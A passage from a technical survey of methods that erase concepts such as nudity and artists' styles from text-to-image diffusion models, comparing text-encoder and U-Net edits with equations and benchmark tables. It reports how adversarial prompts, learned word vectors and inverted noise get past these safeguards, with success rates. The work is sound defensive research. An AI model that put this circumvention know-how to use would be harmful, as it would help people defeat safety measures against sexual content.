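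Fuchi and Takagi also argue that editing the encoder is practical because many image models share a few text encoders, so one edited encoder could serve many of them.

### Why early edits spill over

Styles, landmarks and cartoon characters have names, but nudity can appear in a picture whose prompt contains no word for it. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) began by testing how well an edit to the first block removes nudity. They measured nudity on 931 prompts from I2P and damage to other images on 1,000 everyday captions from COCO.

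The unedited model produced nudity for 24.81% of the I2P prompts. Diff-QuickFix cut this to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on the everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. The researchers then tried a stronger version, training the first block to move its MLP's output towards random vectors whenever the prompt concerned nudity, an idea from research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models. The nudity rate dropped to 0.75% and the CLIP score to 0.187. A model whose pictures no longer match their captions will seldom produce recognisable nudity either, so much of the drop in nudity probably came from general damage to the model.

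Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to the role of the early layers, citing the "bag of concepts" that Toker and colleagues found there. The first block processes word vectors that contain almost no context, and it applies the same weights to every word of every prompt. A feature that helps represent "naked" at this stage probably also helps represent skin, bodies and people in general. If an edit changes that feature, all later blocks receive the distorted version, whatever the prompt.

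The formula for Diff-QuickFix's side effects fits this account, since vectors that share features overlap. The choice of words may also matter. For all the methods they compare, Lee and colleagues define nudity with a list of terms that includes "bare", "exposed" and "stripped", which also appear in captions about trees, brickwork and furniture. "Gogh" hardly ever appears in captions about other subjects, which may be why removing a style this way has much smaller side effects.

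### First-block weights, last-block target

Lee and colleagues' method, HiRM (High-Level Representation Misdirection), still changes only the first block, because tracing had singled it out. But its loss acts on the vectors in the last block, without prescribing what the first block should output. Training works backwards through the 11 fixed blocks to find first-block weights that produce the desired final vectors. ReFACT's search for *v*\* uses the same principle, but for a single matrix instead of a block.

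HiRM comes in two versions, which differ in their targets. The random version, HiRM-R, draws a random direction $r_t$ of length one for each token position *t* and adjusts the first block's weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-c\,r_t\|^2$$

where *T* is the number of positions and $h_t$ is the last block's vector at position *t* for a prompt containing the concept. The coefficient *c*, which Lee and colleagues set to 500, fixes the length of the target. After training, the erased name gives the U-Net a vector with no particular meaning.

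The semantic version, HiRM-S, replaces the random directions with the vectors of an anchor concept:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-c\,s_t\|^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the last block's vector for the anchor at the same position, and *c* is 1. In the running example, "Van Gogh" moves towards "Painting". In the benchmark runs, the anchor was "An image in photo style" for every style and "Elephant" for objects.

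Nudity has no obvious anchor, so they constructed one. They estimated a direction for nudity from the difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without it, then subtracted that direction from the embedding of a nudity prompt. The resulting anchor represents roughly the same scene with the people dressed.

Neither loss has a term for preserving other concepts, and the training uses no examples of them. To erase a style or object, Lee and colleagues train only on its name. The short training, the small number of trained weights and the choice of target limit the damage to other concepts.

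They tested how much the location of the target matters by training the same first-block weights towards random vectors at different points in the encoder. The results below are for nudity, on the same prompts and captions as before. LPIPS measures how much a picture differs from the one the original model produced, and lower is better.

| Where the loss acts | Nudity rate | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
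| Block 1, MLP | 0.75% | 0.187 | 0.60 |
| Block 2, MLP | 0.32% | 0.187 | 0.45 |
| Block 2, self-attention | 3.65% | 0.258 | 0.38 |
| Block 4, self-attention | 3.76% | 0.275 | 0.34 |
| Block 10, self-attention | 4.40% | 0.301 | 0.26 |
| Block 12, MLP | 13.10% | 0.300 | 0.25 |
| Block 12, self-attention | 2.47% | 0.301 | 0.24 |

Late targets did far less damage, although the same weights changed. Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which early targets erase more and retain less. That holds for the MLP targets in the first two blocks, but the self-attention targets in blocks 2 and 4 erased less and retained less than the last block's. The best choice among the late blocks is less certain, because repeating the best setting with other random seeds gave nudity rates from 2.04% to 3.33%, and self-attention in block 11 gave 3.54%. HiRM targets the last block's self-attention, so the loss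 acts on the output projection of that self-attention, one step before the block's final output.

To check how selective the change to the first block was, the researchers compared the 50 most active neurons for each of 51 styles before and after erasing Van Gogh. For Van Gogh, the overlap fell to 0.09 in the first block and 0.14 in the last, where 1 means identical sets. It stayed high in both blocks for the other styles. Training can evidently change early layers in a way that affects mainly one concept, even though those layers may serve many, and a target at the end of the encoder helps it find such a change.

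### Styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas

Lee and colleagues measured the removal of styles and objects with *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark built from pictures of 20 kinds of object in 60 styles. The procedure first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trains a classifier to recognise each style and object. After an erasure, the model generates images from prompts of the form "A Dogs image in Crayon style", and the classifier labels them.

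*Unlearning accuracy* is the share of images generated for the erased concept that the classifier does not label as that concept. *In-domain retention* is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly for other concepts of the same kind, such as the remaining styles after one is removed. *Cross-domain retention* is the same measure for concepts of the other kind, such as objects after a style is removed. Higher is better for all three. The table gives the first two as percentages, along with the memory each method needs. The last three rows are methods that fine-tune the denoiser.

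| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.40 | 93.91 | 94.00 | 98.37 | 1.60 GB |
| HiRM-R | 95.50 | 89.31 | 93.20 | 98.18 | 1.60 GB |
| HiRM-S | 96.20 | 92.67 | 96.20 | 97.77 | 1.60 GB |
| ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 92.15 | 55.78 | 16.30 GB |
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 86.91 | 96.35 | 19.90 GB |
| MACE | 54.69 | 89.85 | 67.65 | 98.52 | 10.66 GB |

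Editing the text encoder compares well with fine-tuning the denoiser for removing a concept, and it is much faster. Lee and colleagues report a training time of 1.6 seconds per concept in their conference slides, compared with 175 seconds for MACE, the fastest denoiser method they list.

HiRM's advantage over Diff-QuickFix is much smaller than the nudity results suggest. For styles, Diff-QuickFix did slightly better on both measures. For objects, HiRM-S erased about two points more and preserved slightly less. So when a concept has a distinctive name, solving for one matrix works about as well as training a whole block.

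Random targets mainly harmed styles. After a style was removed, HiRM-R kept 89.31% of the other styles, while HiRM-S kept 92.67%. After an object was removed, HiRM-R kept 92.57% of styles and HiRM-S kept 96.84%, according to *object erasing on unlearncanvas*, a collection of benchmark results on Wizwand. This may be partly because the loss treats all token positions alike. Under CLIP's masked attention, the vector at the start marker is the same in every prompt, so when HiRM-R pushes that vector in a random direction, it affects every other prompt too. In HiRM-S, the anchor has the same start vector as the erased concept, so the loss holds that vector in place. Lee and colleagues list the equal treatment of tokens as a limitation that may suppress unrelated information.

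Removing several concepts at once is harder for HiRM. The researchers trained a separate small add-on for each of six styles and averaged them. Unlearning accuracy was 88.33%, but in-domain retention fell to 65.56%, meaning the classifier misclassified about a third of the pictures in other styles. The researchers attribute this to the plain averaging and expect better merging methods to help.

UnlearnCanvas favours edits to the encoder because every prompt names the concept in the same words. Many of the styles, such as "Meteor Shower" and "Magic Cube", are dataset labels that nobody would paraphrase. The benchmark has no indirect prompts such as "Starry Night", so high unlearning accuracy shows only that the name no longer produces the concept. Leaving the U-Net unchanged does have one practical benefit, because the edited encoder can be used with other denoisers. Lee and colleagues moved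 theirs to FLUX.1 and also combined it with edited denoisers.

### Self-attention or multilayer perceptrons?

Unlike Basu and colleagues, Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the text encoder stores knowledge mainly in its MLPs, as earlier research had found for language models. They tried to erase Snoopy by training only some of the encoder's weights. Training the first self-attention layer had almost no effect, whether they changed only its output projection or all four of its matrices. Training only the MLPs removed Snoopy by the fifth pass through the pictures. Also training the last self-attention layer removed him sooner, about as fast as training the entire encoder.

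Diff-QuickFix, however, removes concepts by editing the output projection, the same matrix where edits made no difference here. The different results must therefore come partly from how each method changes the matrix.

The number of weights being trained is one likely factor. Fuchi and Takagi's optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so ten updates at a learning rate of 0.00001 move no weight by much more than 0.0001. The 12 MLPs have about 57 million weights, and small changes to all of them can add up. The output projection has 96 times fewer weights, so the same recipe can barely alter what it does. Diff-QuickFix has no such limit per weight and changes the matrix as much as its formula requires. HiRM also succeeded in the first block, using more passes and, for styles and objects, a learning rate five times higher. But it trains that block's MLP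 and self-attention together, so its result doesn't show which of the two matters.

The two studies also test different senses of "stored". Tracing tests whether part of the model has a causal role in producing a concept, while training only some of the weights tests whether changing those weights can edit the concept. The results are compatible if the first layer combines "Van" and "Gogh" into one name and the MLPs above it compute what the name implies.

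ReFACT supports the idea that the later MLPs can be edited. Arad and colleagues got their best results by editing the MLP in layer 7 for roles and appearances and the one in layer 9 for default attributes such as the colour of roses, although facial expressions responded more to edits in lower layers. Diff-QuickFix failed when Basu and colleagues applied it to later self-attention layers. It copies what the anchor would have produced at the edited layer, but earlier layers have already added information about Van Gogh to the running vector. ReFACT instead searches for a value that gives the right output at the end of the encoder, so it can compensate for what earlier layers added. Diff-QuickFix's failures in the later layers may therefore be due more to its choice of target than to where the encoder stores a style.

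## Training the text encoder to withstand adversarial prompts

Small edits such as Diff-QuickFix and HiRM work from a concept's name or a short list of related terms, which adversarial prompts can avoid. To counter such prompts, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. The method uses *adversarial training*, a technique from image classification in which a model keeps training on the inputs that currently defeat it. They tried it on both networks of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their results compare the text encoder and the U-Net directly.

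### An attack inside the training loop

AdvUnlearn nests one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'}\;\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

θ stands for the weights being trained. The inner problem is to find a modified prompt *c*\* that makes the edited model predict nearly the same noise as the original model does for the erased concept. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that *c*\* also stops working. Training repeats this for 1,000 rounds, with a new search against the current weights in each round.

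For the outer loss, Zhang and colleagues first used the loss of ESD, which steers the U-Net's noise predictions away from a concept. Adding the adversarial search to ESD lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but it raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. They therefore added a second term to protect ordinary pictures:

$$\ell_u(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\tilde c)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

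The original weights are θ₀, and $\tilde c$ is a prompt from a *retain set*. The term penalises any change in the model's predictions for these prompts, and its weight, γ, is 0.3 for nudity. The retain set has 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [object]", and each round uses five of them. A language model screened out any prompts related to the erased concept.

For the U-Net, adding the retain set brought FID back down to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose to 64.79%, so most of the robustness gained through adversarial training was lost.

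### The same training on both networks

Zhang and colleagues then trained the text encoder instead. The attack in this comparison, UnlearnDiffAtk, uses full access to the edited model to search for adversarial prompts.

| Method | Network trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
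| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Applying ESD to the text encoder instead of the U-Net almost eliminated successful attacks, but it also more than tripled FID. General damage to image generation therefore probably explains much of the low attack success rate.

The two AdvUnlearn rows are a fairer comparison. Both runs used the same kind of loss and a retain set, and they ended with almost the same FID, but attacks succeeded about a third as often against the edited encoder as against the edited U-Net. On the U-Net, AdvUnlearn lowered the attack success rate by only eight percentage points compared with plain ESD.

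When applied to the text encoder, AdvUnlearn reversed most of the damage that ESD did to FID, but its attack success rate was nearly 18 points higher. AdvUnlearn adds both the adversarial search and the retain set to ESD. The table has no row for an encoder trained with the retain set but without the search, so it doesn't show how much of the robustness comes from adversarial training.

FID also makes the encoder edit look slightly better than it is. AdvUnlearn lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.311 to 0.290, whereas ESD on the U-Net lowered it only to 0.302. Pictures made with the edited encoder are still realistic but match their captions less well.

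The method is also slow. Each round took 79 seconds on one GPU, or about 22 hours for the full 1,000 rounds. A faster version replaces the 30-step search with a single step and needs about three and a half hours, but attacks succeeded against it 28.87% of the time.

### DES: moving unsafe prompts far away

Later methods dropped the adversarial search and trained on plainly worded prompts. *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) introduced one such method, DES (Distorting Embedding Space), which fine-tunes the whole text encoder in about 90 seconds on 6,911 pairs of unsafe and safe prompts.

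HiRM's anchor for nudity is roughly the same scene with the people dressed. DES does nearly the opposite. For each unsafe prompt, it looks through all the safe prompts and picks the one whose embedding is *least* similar. Ahn and Jung found that even these embeddings had a positive cosine similarity with the embedding of the word "nudity", so they subtract some of that direction:

$$t_i=s_i^*-\lambda\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

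Here $s_i^*$ is the embedding of the chosen safe prompt, *n* is the embedding of "nudity", and $t_i$ is the new target for the unsafe prompt.

Training combines three losses. The first moves each unsafe embedding towards its target. The second keeps safe embeddings close to their original values, and constrains prompts unrelated to nudity more strongly than ambiguous ones. The third makes the encoder represent the word "nudity" like an empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts its embedding gets nothing useful.

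An unsafe prompt can therefore produce an unrelated picture, such as a painting of a fox. That may be acceptable in a safety measure, but it would annoy a user whose harmless prompt was treated as unsafe.

DES reduced the number of body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts from 851 to 16, of which 15 were feet, bellies or armpits. AdvUnlearn left 27 detections and ESD left 105. DES also improved FID slightly, from 16.57 to 15.44, but the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52 (on a scale of 100).

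Ahn and Jung argue that training on ordinary sentences also protects against machine-optimised adversarial prompts because the encoder places both kinds of prompt in the same region. Before training, the embeddings of adversarial prompts were positively correlated with that of "nudity". After training, the correlation was negative, although DES had not trained on any of these prompts. This explanation is plausible for attacks like Ring-A-Bell, which look for prompts with embeddings close to those of the erased concept. An attack that produced nudity using prompts from a different region would be a harder test.

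### TEA: making two kinds of prompt look alike

Text Encoder Alignment (TEA; Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) needs far less data. A language model wrote 50 prompts describing nudity and five anchor prompts for each, such as "woman wading in lake wearing swimsuit" for a nude woman standing in a lake. The aim is to make the encoder's outputs for the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable.

To measure this during training, TEA uses a *discriminator*, a small two-layer network. It takes the encoder's output vector for one token and estimates the probability *D* that the token came from a concept prompt. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the discriminator. The second holds the discriminator fixed and changes the encoder so that tokens from concept prompts look like tokens from anchors:

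$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(1-D(h_t^c)\big)$$

Here $h_t^c$ is the encoder's vector for token *t* of a concept prompt, and *T* is the number of non-padding tokens. The loss for a token is 2.30 if the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that it came from a concept prompt, and 0.69 if the probability is 50%, a random guess.

The encoder could also lower this loss by making anchors look like nudity. A *preservation loss* discourages this by keeping each anchor token's vector $h_t^a$ close in direction to the original encoder's vector $h_t^{a,0}$:

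$$L_{\text{pres}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-\cos(h_t^a,\,h_t^{a,0})\big)$$

A vector that keeps its direction adds nothing to the loss, and one that turns by 60 degrees adds 0.5 before averaging. In the encoder's total loss, the adversarial term has a weight of 0.5 and the preservation term has a weight of 1.

Both kinds of prompt go through the current encoder at every step. When Farashah and colleagues compared concept prompts with fixed vectors from the original encoder instead, the discriminator soon became so accurate that it no longer gave the encoder a useful training signal. The full method makes two passes over the 250 pairs, or about 16 updates, in around five seconds.

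TEA applies the adversarial loss to every token, including shared words such as "woman" and "lake", because in CLIP the vectors of words after "nude" can carry the concept too. When the researchers trained only on the words that express nudity, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion prompts was 28.30%, compared with 1.20% for the full method.

The exact wording of the anchors matters less. Farashah and colleagues also tried anchors that left out the word for nudity without mentioning clothes. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of adversarial prompts, was 2.50% with these anchors and 1.14% with the others, and the CLIP score was the same. They attribute the small difference to anchors such as "a woman taking a bath", which still suggest nudity.

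### A bound on the remaining risk

Farashah and colleagues support the method with a mathematical bound:

$$R_c\;\le\;R_a+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}(D_c,D_a)$$

The left side is the *concept risk* $R_c$, the probability that the edited model produces nudity when given a concept prompt. $R_a$ is the same probability for anchor prompts, which should be close to zero if the edit does not affect them. The last term measures how well the best classifier in a set $\mathcal H$ could distinguish the embeddings of concept prompts, $D_c$, from those of anchor prompts, $D_a$. The value of $d_{\mathcal H}$ is twice the largest gap that any of these classifiers produces between the shares of concept and anchor embeddings it flags.

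Suppose that 1% of pictures from anchor prompts contain nudity. Before the edit, a classifier might flag every concept embedding and no anchor embedding. The gap is then 1, and the bound is 1% plus 100%, which is too high to rule anything out. If the best classifier after the edit flags 12% of concept embeddings and 4% of anchor embeddings, the gap is 0.08, and the concept risk is at most 1% plus 8%, or 9%.

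The bound holds because the U-Net is fixed, so the chance of nudity depends only on the text embedding. If concept prompts still produced nudity much more often than anchors, a classifier could tell their embeddings apart by the probability that the U-Net generates nudity from each one. $\mathcal H$ must include classifiers that use this probability.

TEA's small discriminator is much weaker than that. It processes one token at a time, while the U-Net processes the whole embedding, so chance-level accuracy from the discriminator does not show that $d_{\mathcal H}$ is small. The bound also covers only prompts from the distribution of concept prompts, which excludes the unusual prompts an attacker might deliberately search for.

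### Testing separability layer by layer

Farashah and colleagues estimated the separation between concept and anchor prompts at every layer of the encoder. They averaged each prompt's token vectors, trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and measured its error ε on prompts it had not seen. The *proxy A-distance* is

$$\text{PAD}=2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

It is 2 when the classifier makes no mistakes and 0 when it does no better than guessing. The researchers averaged the result over ten random splits of the data.

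In the original encoder, the two kinds of prompt were separable at every layer. This is weak evidence of where the encoder stores nudity, since the prompts already differ in wording at the input. TEA reduced the distance between them at every transformer layer, most strongly in the last ones, whose output goes to the U-Net. As a control, the researchers compared concept prompts with unrelated COCO captions, and the distance stayed close to 2. TEA had therefore moved concept prompts closer to their anchors without making all prompts alike.

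TEA reduced separability but did not eliminate it, and the remaining separation affects the bound. If the proxy A-distance were used for $d_{\mathcal H}$, the last term would fall to one percentage point only when the classifier was wrong 49.5% of the time. The main evidence for the method is therefore its measured attack success rates.

DES reduced the distance between concept prompts and anchors less than TEA did, although it resists attacks about as well. The smaller reduction is expected because DES moves unsafe prompts to distant targets instead of to their dressed counterparts. The defence can work even if an unsafe prompt remains easy to recognise, as long as its embedding no longer makes the U-Net produce nudity.

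### Attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Farashah and colleagues tested TEA and ten other methods on three sets of adversarial prompts, from MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and P4D. The table gives the average attack success rate over the three sets for the most relevant methods, along with their FID and CLIP scores on 5,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Network changed | Average attack success rate | FID | CLIP score |
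|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 92.58% | – | 31.45 |
| TEA | text encoder | 1.14% | 13.96 | 30.72 |
| DES | text encoder | 1.18% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 1.38% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 55.96% | 10.34 | 31.10 |
| GLoCE | U-Net | 3.10% | 13.98 | 30.16 |
| SalUn | U-Net | 4.03% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| ESD | U-Net | 32.62% | 11.96 | 30.55 |

The FID values are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. The original model has no FID value here, probably because the researchers used its own images as the reference.

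TEA, DES and AdvUnlearn are practically tied on robustness. One more success among the 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts would raise a method's average by 0.31 points, while TEA and DES differ by only 0.04 points. The methods differ more clearly in training time, which Farashah and colleagues put at about 15 hours for AdvUnlearn, 90 seconds for DES and five seconds for TEA.

GLoCE comes close to these three by changing the U-Net. It adds small modules that act only when the image features match the erased concept, which makes generation about 20% slower. SalUn also reached a low rate but damaged ordinary pictures much more. Editing the encoder does not guarantee success, since more than half of the attacks still worked against Safe-CLIP, which fine-tunes the encoder to map unsafe prompts to safe counterparts.

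Another approach leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and filters its activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. A developer can then turn off the features associated with nudity. The filter runs whenever the model encodes a prompt, and anyone who controls the software can remove it.

### Damage that FID and CLIP score miss

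Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the usual scores don't capture much of the damage from these edits. They used TIFA, a benchmark with 4,081 prompts and about 25,800 questions on details such as the number and colour of objects in a picture. A vision-language model answers the questions about each picture.

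The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3. DES scored 71.6, even though its FID was better than the original model's, and AdvUnlearn scored 63.1. DES lost 13 points on prompts about food. Its CLIP scores were almost the same across categories, so they did not reflect this drop.

Safe-CLIP scored 60.1, but this result may not apply to every version of the method. Yousaf and colleagues found that it lowered the CLIP score from 26.5 to 22.3, while Ahn and Jung had measured a smaller drop, from 26.46 to 25.73. MACE, which changes the denoiser, scored 62.6, so the damage is not limited to encoder edits.

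Yousaf and colleagues attribute the loss to changes in how the text embeddings are arranged. After an encoder edit, the embeddings of harmless prompts lie closer together, and some have different nearest neighbours. DES reduced their spread, measured as the average squared distance from the mean, to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn to about 72%. The usual safeguard keeps the embedding of each harmless prompt close to its original position, but it still allows small shifts that together change where the embeddings lie relative to one another.

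The researchers also tried to repair the problem, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation between spread and TIFA score across a few methods. Their method, SAGE, adds two terms to DES that preserve the spread and the similarities between neighbouring prompts. SAGE scored 75.4 on TIFA, and its average attack success rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for DES. These results show that much of the damage was avoidable.

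Preserving the old neighbourhoods can also restore some of what the edit removed. In a smaller test, 14.0% of Ring-A-Bell attacks succeeded against a simpler version of SAGE, compared with 2.8% against the final version, which keeps neighbours similar even after shifting their embeddings in the direction of "nudity".

### Do prompt-based tests favour the encoder?

Farashah and colleagues conclude that erasing a concept in the text encoder is more robust against adversarial attacks, and Ahn and Jung conclude something similar. The evidence for this is stronger from attacks adapted to each edited model than from fixed sets of prompts. Using UnlearnDiffAtk, Ahn and Jung measured attack success rates of 18.31% for DES and 19.72% for AdvUnlearn, compared with 24.65% for SalUn, 60.56% for ESD and 64.08% for GLoCE. In the same study, GLoCE let through only 2.93% of the fixed adversarial prompts,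 so its protection depended heavily on the attacker not adapting. But Safe-CLIP, which also edits the encoder, did worst of these methods, at 77.46%.

All of these attacks use prompts, which must pass through the text encoder, so editing the encoder has an advantage over editing the U-Net. An edited U-Net has to avoid nudity for every embedding the original encoder can produce, while an edited encoder only has to stop producing the embeddings that lead to nudity. The U-Net can then keep its full ability to depict nudity, because a search over prompts can exploit that ability only if some prompt still produces a suitable embedding.

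This is a reasonable test for a company that runs the model on its own servers and accepts only text, because its users face the same restriction. It is less informative about a model whose weights are public, or about what the U-Net has retained.

Some tests loosen the restriction. CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure) learns a new word vector from pictures of the erased concept, which need not match any word in the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found that AdvUnlearn held up less well against CCE than against UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack success rate was 39.44% compared with 21.13% for nudity, and 28% compared with 2% for Van Gogh's style. The learned vector still enters at the encoder's input and passes through all the edited layers, so even this test may underestimate what the U-Net can do.

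Results with CCE vary widely between studies. *BARRIER* (2026) reports that CCE produced nudity 66.31% of the time against AdvUnlearn, while another attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, did so 3.40% of the time. Ahn and Jung report a CCE success rate of only 6.15% for AdvUnlearn, close to 5.76% for DES and 4.27% for SalUn. But their version of the attack was weak, producing nudity only 35.13% of the time even with the unedited model, compared with 94.73% in *BARRIER*. The small differences they found between methods therefore do not show whether editing the encoder or the U-Net works better. In *BARRIER*, the stronger attack succeeded only 4.21% of the time against STEREO, which also uses adversarial training.

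TEA has not yet been tested this way. Farashah and colleagues gave attackers full access to the model, but used only attacks that work through prompts (UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell). They also leave open whether fine-tuning the edited encoder could restore the concept.

Denoiser edits have similar weaknesses. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) used three of them, ESD, UCE and Receler, to erase everyday objects and animals. With ordinary prompts, the share of pictures showing the object fell from 96.1% to between 15.0% and 26.5%. The methods largely failed when the researchers supplied learned embeddings or started generation from noise computed backwards from a picture of the object. With such noise, an empty prompt and full access to the model, the object appeared in more than 90% of pictures for methods without adversarial training.

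That figure probably exaggerates how much the edited U-Nets had retained, because noise computed from a picture already contains much of the picture. Weng and colleagues did not test encoder edits, but these would have little text to act on when the prompt is empty.

A more direct test would bypass the text encoders and give both kinds of edited model the same text embeddings. An edited U-Net might or might not respond to the original encoder's embedding of a nudity prompt. A model with only its text encoder edited would respond as it did before the erasure, because its U-Net has not changed.

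## Removing a concept by changing the denoising network

An edit to the U-Net can change how the network processes text or how it forms an image. The cross-attention key and value projections process the text, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 they hold about 19 million of the U-Net's 860 million weights. The remaining weights form the image. Researchers call both kinds of edit "removing a concept from the U-Net", but the two give quite different evidence about where the concept was stored.

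### ESD: steering away from a concept

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the U-Net method in several of the comparisons so far, comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs the concept's name and no pictures. At each training step, the U-Net under edit partly denoises an image for the prompt "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original U-Net then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the edited U-Net learns to match a combination of the two predictions. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes this out as a loss:

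$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)]\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the edited weights, θ₀ for the original ones, *c* for the embedding of the concept's name and η for the strength of the erasure, usually 1.

The inner bracket is the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, but with a minus sign. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the original U-Net predicts 1.0 with an empty prompt and 1.4 with "Van Gogh". The target is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would use 1.0 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 4.0. The edited model would use 1.0 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −2.0, provided its empty-prompt prediction has not changed. So the edited model steers away from the style rather than just ignoring the name. The target comes from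 the original model's knowledge of Van Gogh, and nothing in the loss requires the edited model to lose that knowledge.

Training takes 1,000 updates with one latent each. Gandikota and colleagues describe two variants: *ESD-x*, which trains only the cross-attention layers, and *ESD-u*, which trains only the other layers. They based the distinction on the activity of attention layers while the model drew two similar cars from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed whether or not the word was there. They therefore recommend ESD-x for an artist's name and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images when the prompt doesn't mention it.

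In a test of ESD-x, 13 people saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. The original model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After ESD-x erased the artist, the imitations scored 1.12. Imitations of artists that had not been erased scored 2.92, a fairly small drop.

Erasing nudity with ESD-u cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, produced 417. Erasing objects was harder. Across ten separate erasures, a classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object, but it also fell to 63.2% on the other nine. Accuracy on churches was still 54.2% after they were erased, because the edit tended to remove crosses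 and leave the building.

### Cross-attention or the other weights?

Two studies compare the variants directly. For nudity, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports the share of I2P pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased ten objects and three styles and measured how often a classifier still recognised them.

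| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity, NudeNet threshold 0.3 (original model 16.69%) | 10.25% | 5.32% |
| Nudity, NudeNet threshold 0.5 (original model 10.91%) | 5.83% | 2.36% |
| Erased object or style, ordinary prompts | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Erased object or style, learned word vector | 65.9% | 31.8% |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 71.3% | 70.4% |

ESD-u erased more than ESD-x in every row. The two look almost equally good at removing objects and styles when tested with ordinary prompts, but a word vector learned from pictures brought the concept back twice as often after ESD-x as after ESD-u. Training the layers that form the image evidently removes something that training the cross-attention layers does not.

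ESD-u also did hardly any more damage to unrelated concepts, but it did more damage to neighbouring ones. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, other artists' pictures lost some of their style too, while ESD-x left them almost unchanged.

ESD-x's weakness on nudity may be partly due to its loss, and not only to its restriction to cross-attention. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports that training cross-attention alone with a different loss, called SDD, reduced nudity well below the level of ESD-x. It concludes that training the other layers is unnecessary for this purpose.

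ESD-x also affects prompts that don't use the erased wording. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase descriptions of the Eiffel Tower that don't contain its name, such as "Parisian Iron Lady". Prompts that did name the tower then produced it in 38 of 100 pictures on average, down from 79. ESD-x can also change cross-attention weights that act on image features, such as the matrix that computes the queries, so it doesn't only edit how the U-Net processes text. To do only that, a method would have to change only the key and value projections.

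### UCE: solving for the projections

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) is such a method. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the key and value projections of every cross-attention layer without any training. They choose a set *E* of concepts to erase and a set *P* to preserve, and solve

$$\min_{W'}\;\sum_{c_i\in E}\|W'c_i-Wc_i^*\|_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|W'c_j-Wc_j\|_2^2$$

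for each projection matrix *W*. The vector $c_i$ is the text embedding of a concept to erase, at the last token of its name, and $c_i^*$ is the embedding of its anchor. The first sum makes the new matrix *W′* treat "Van Gogh" as the old one treated "art". The second keeps its output for the preserved concepts as it was. For nudity, the anchor is the empty prompt.

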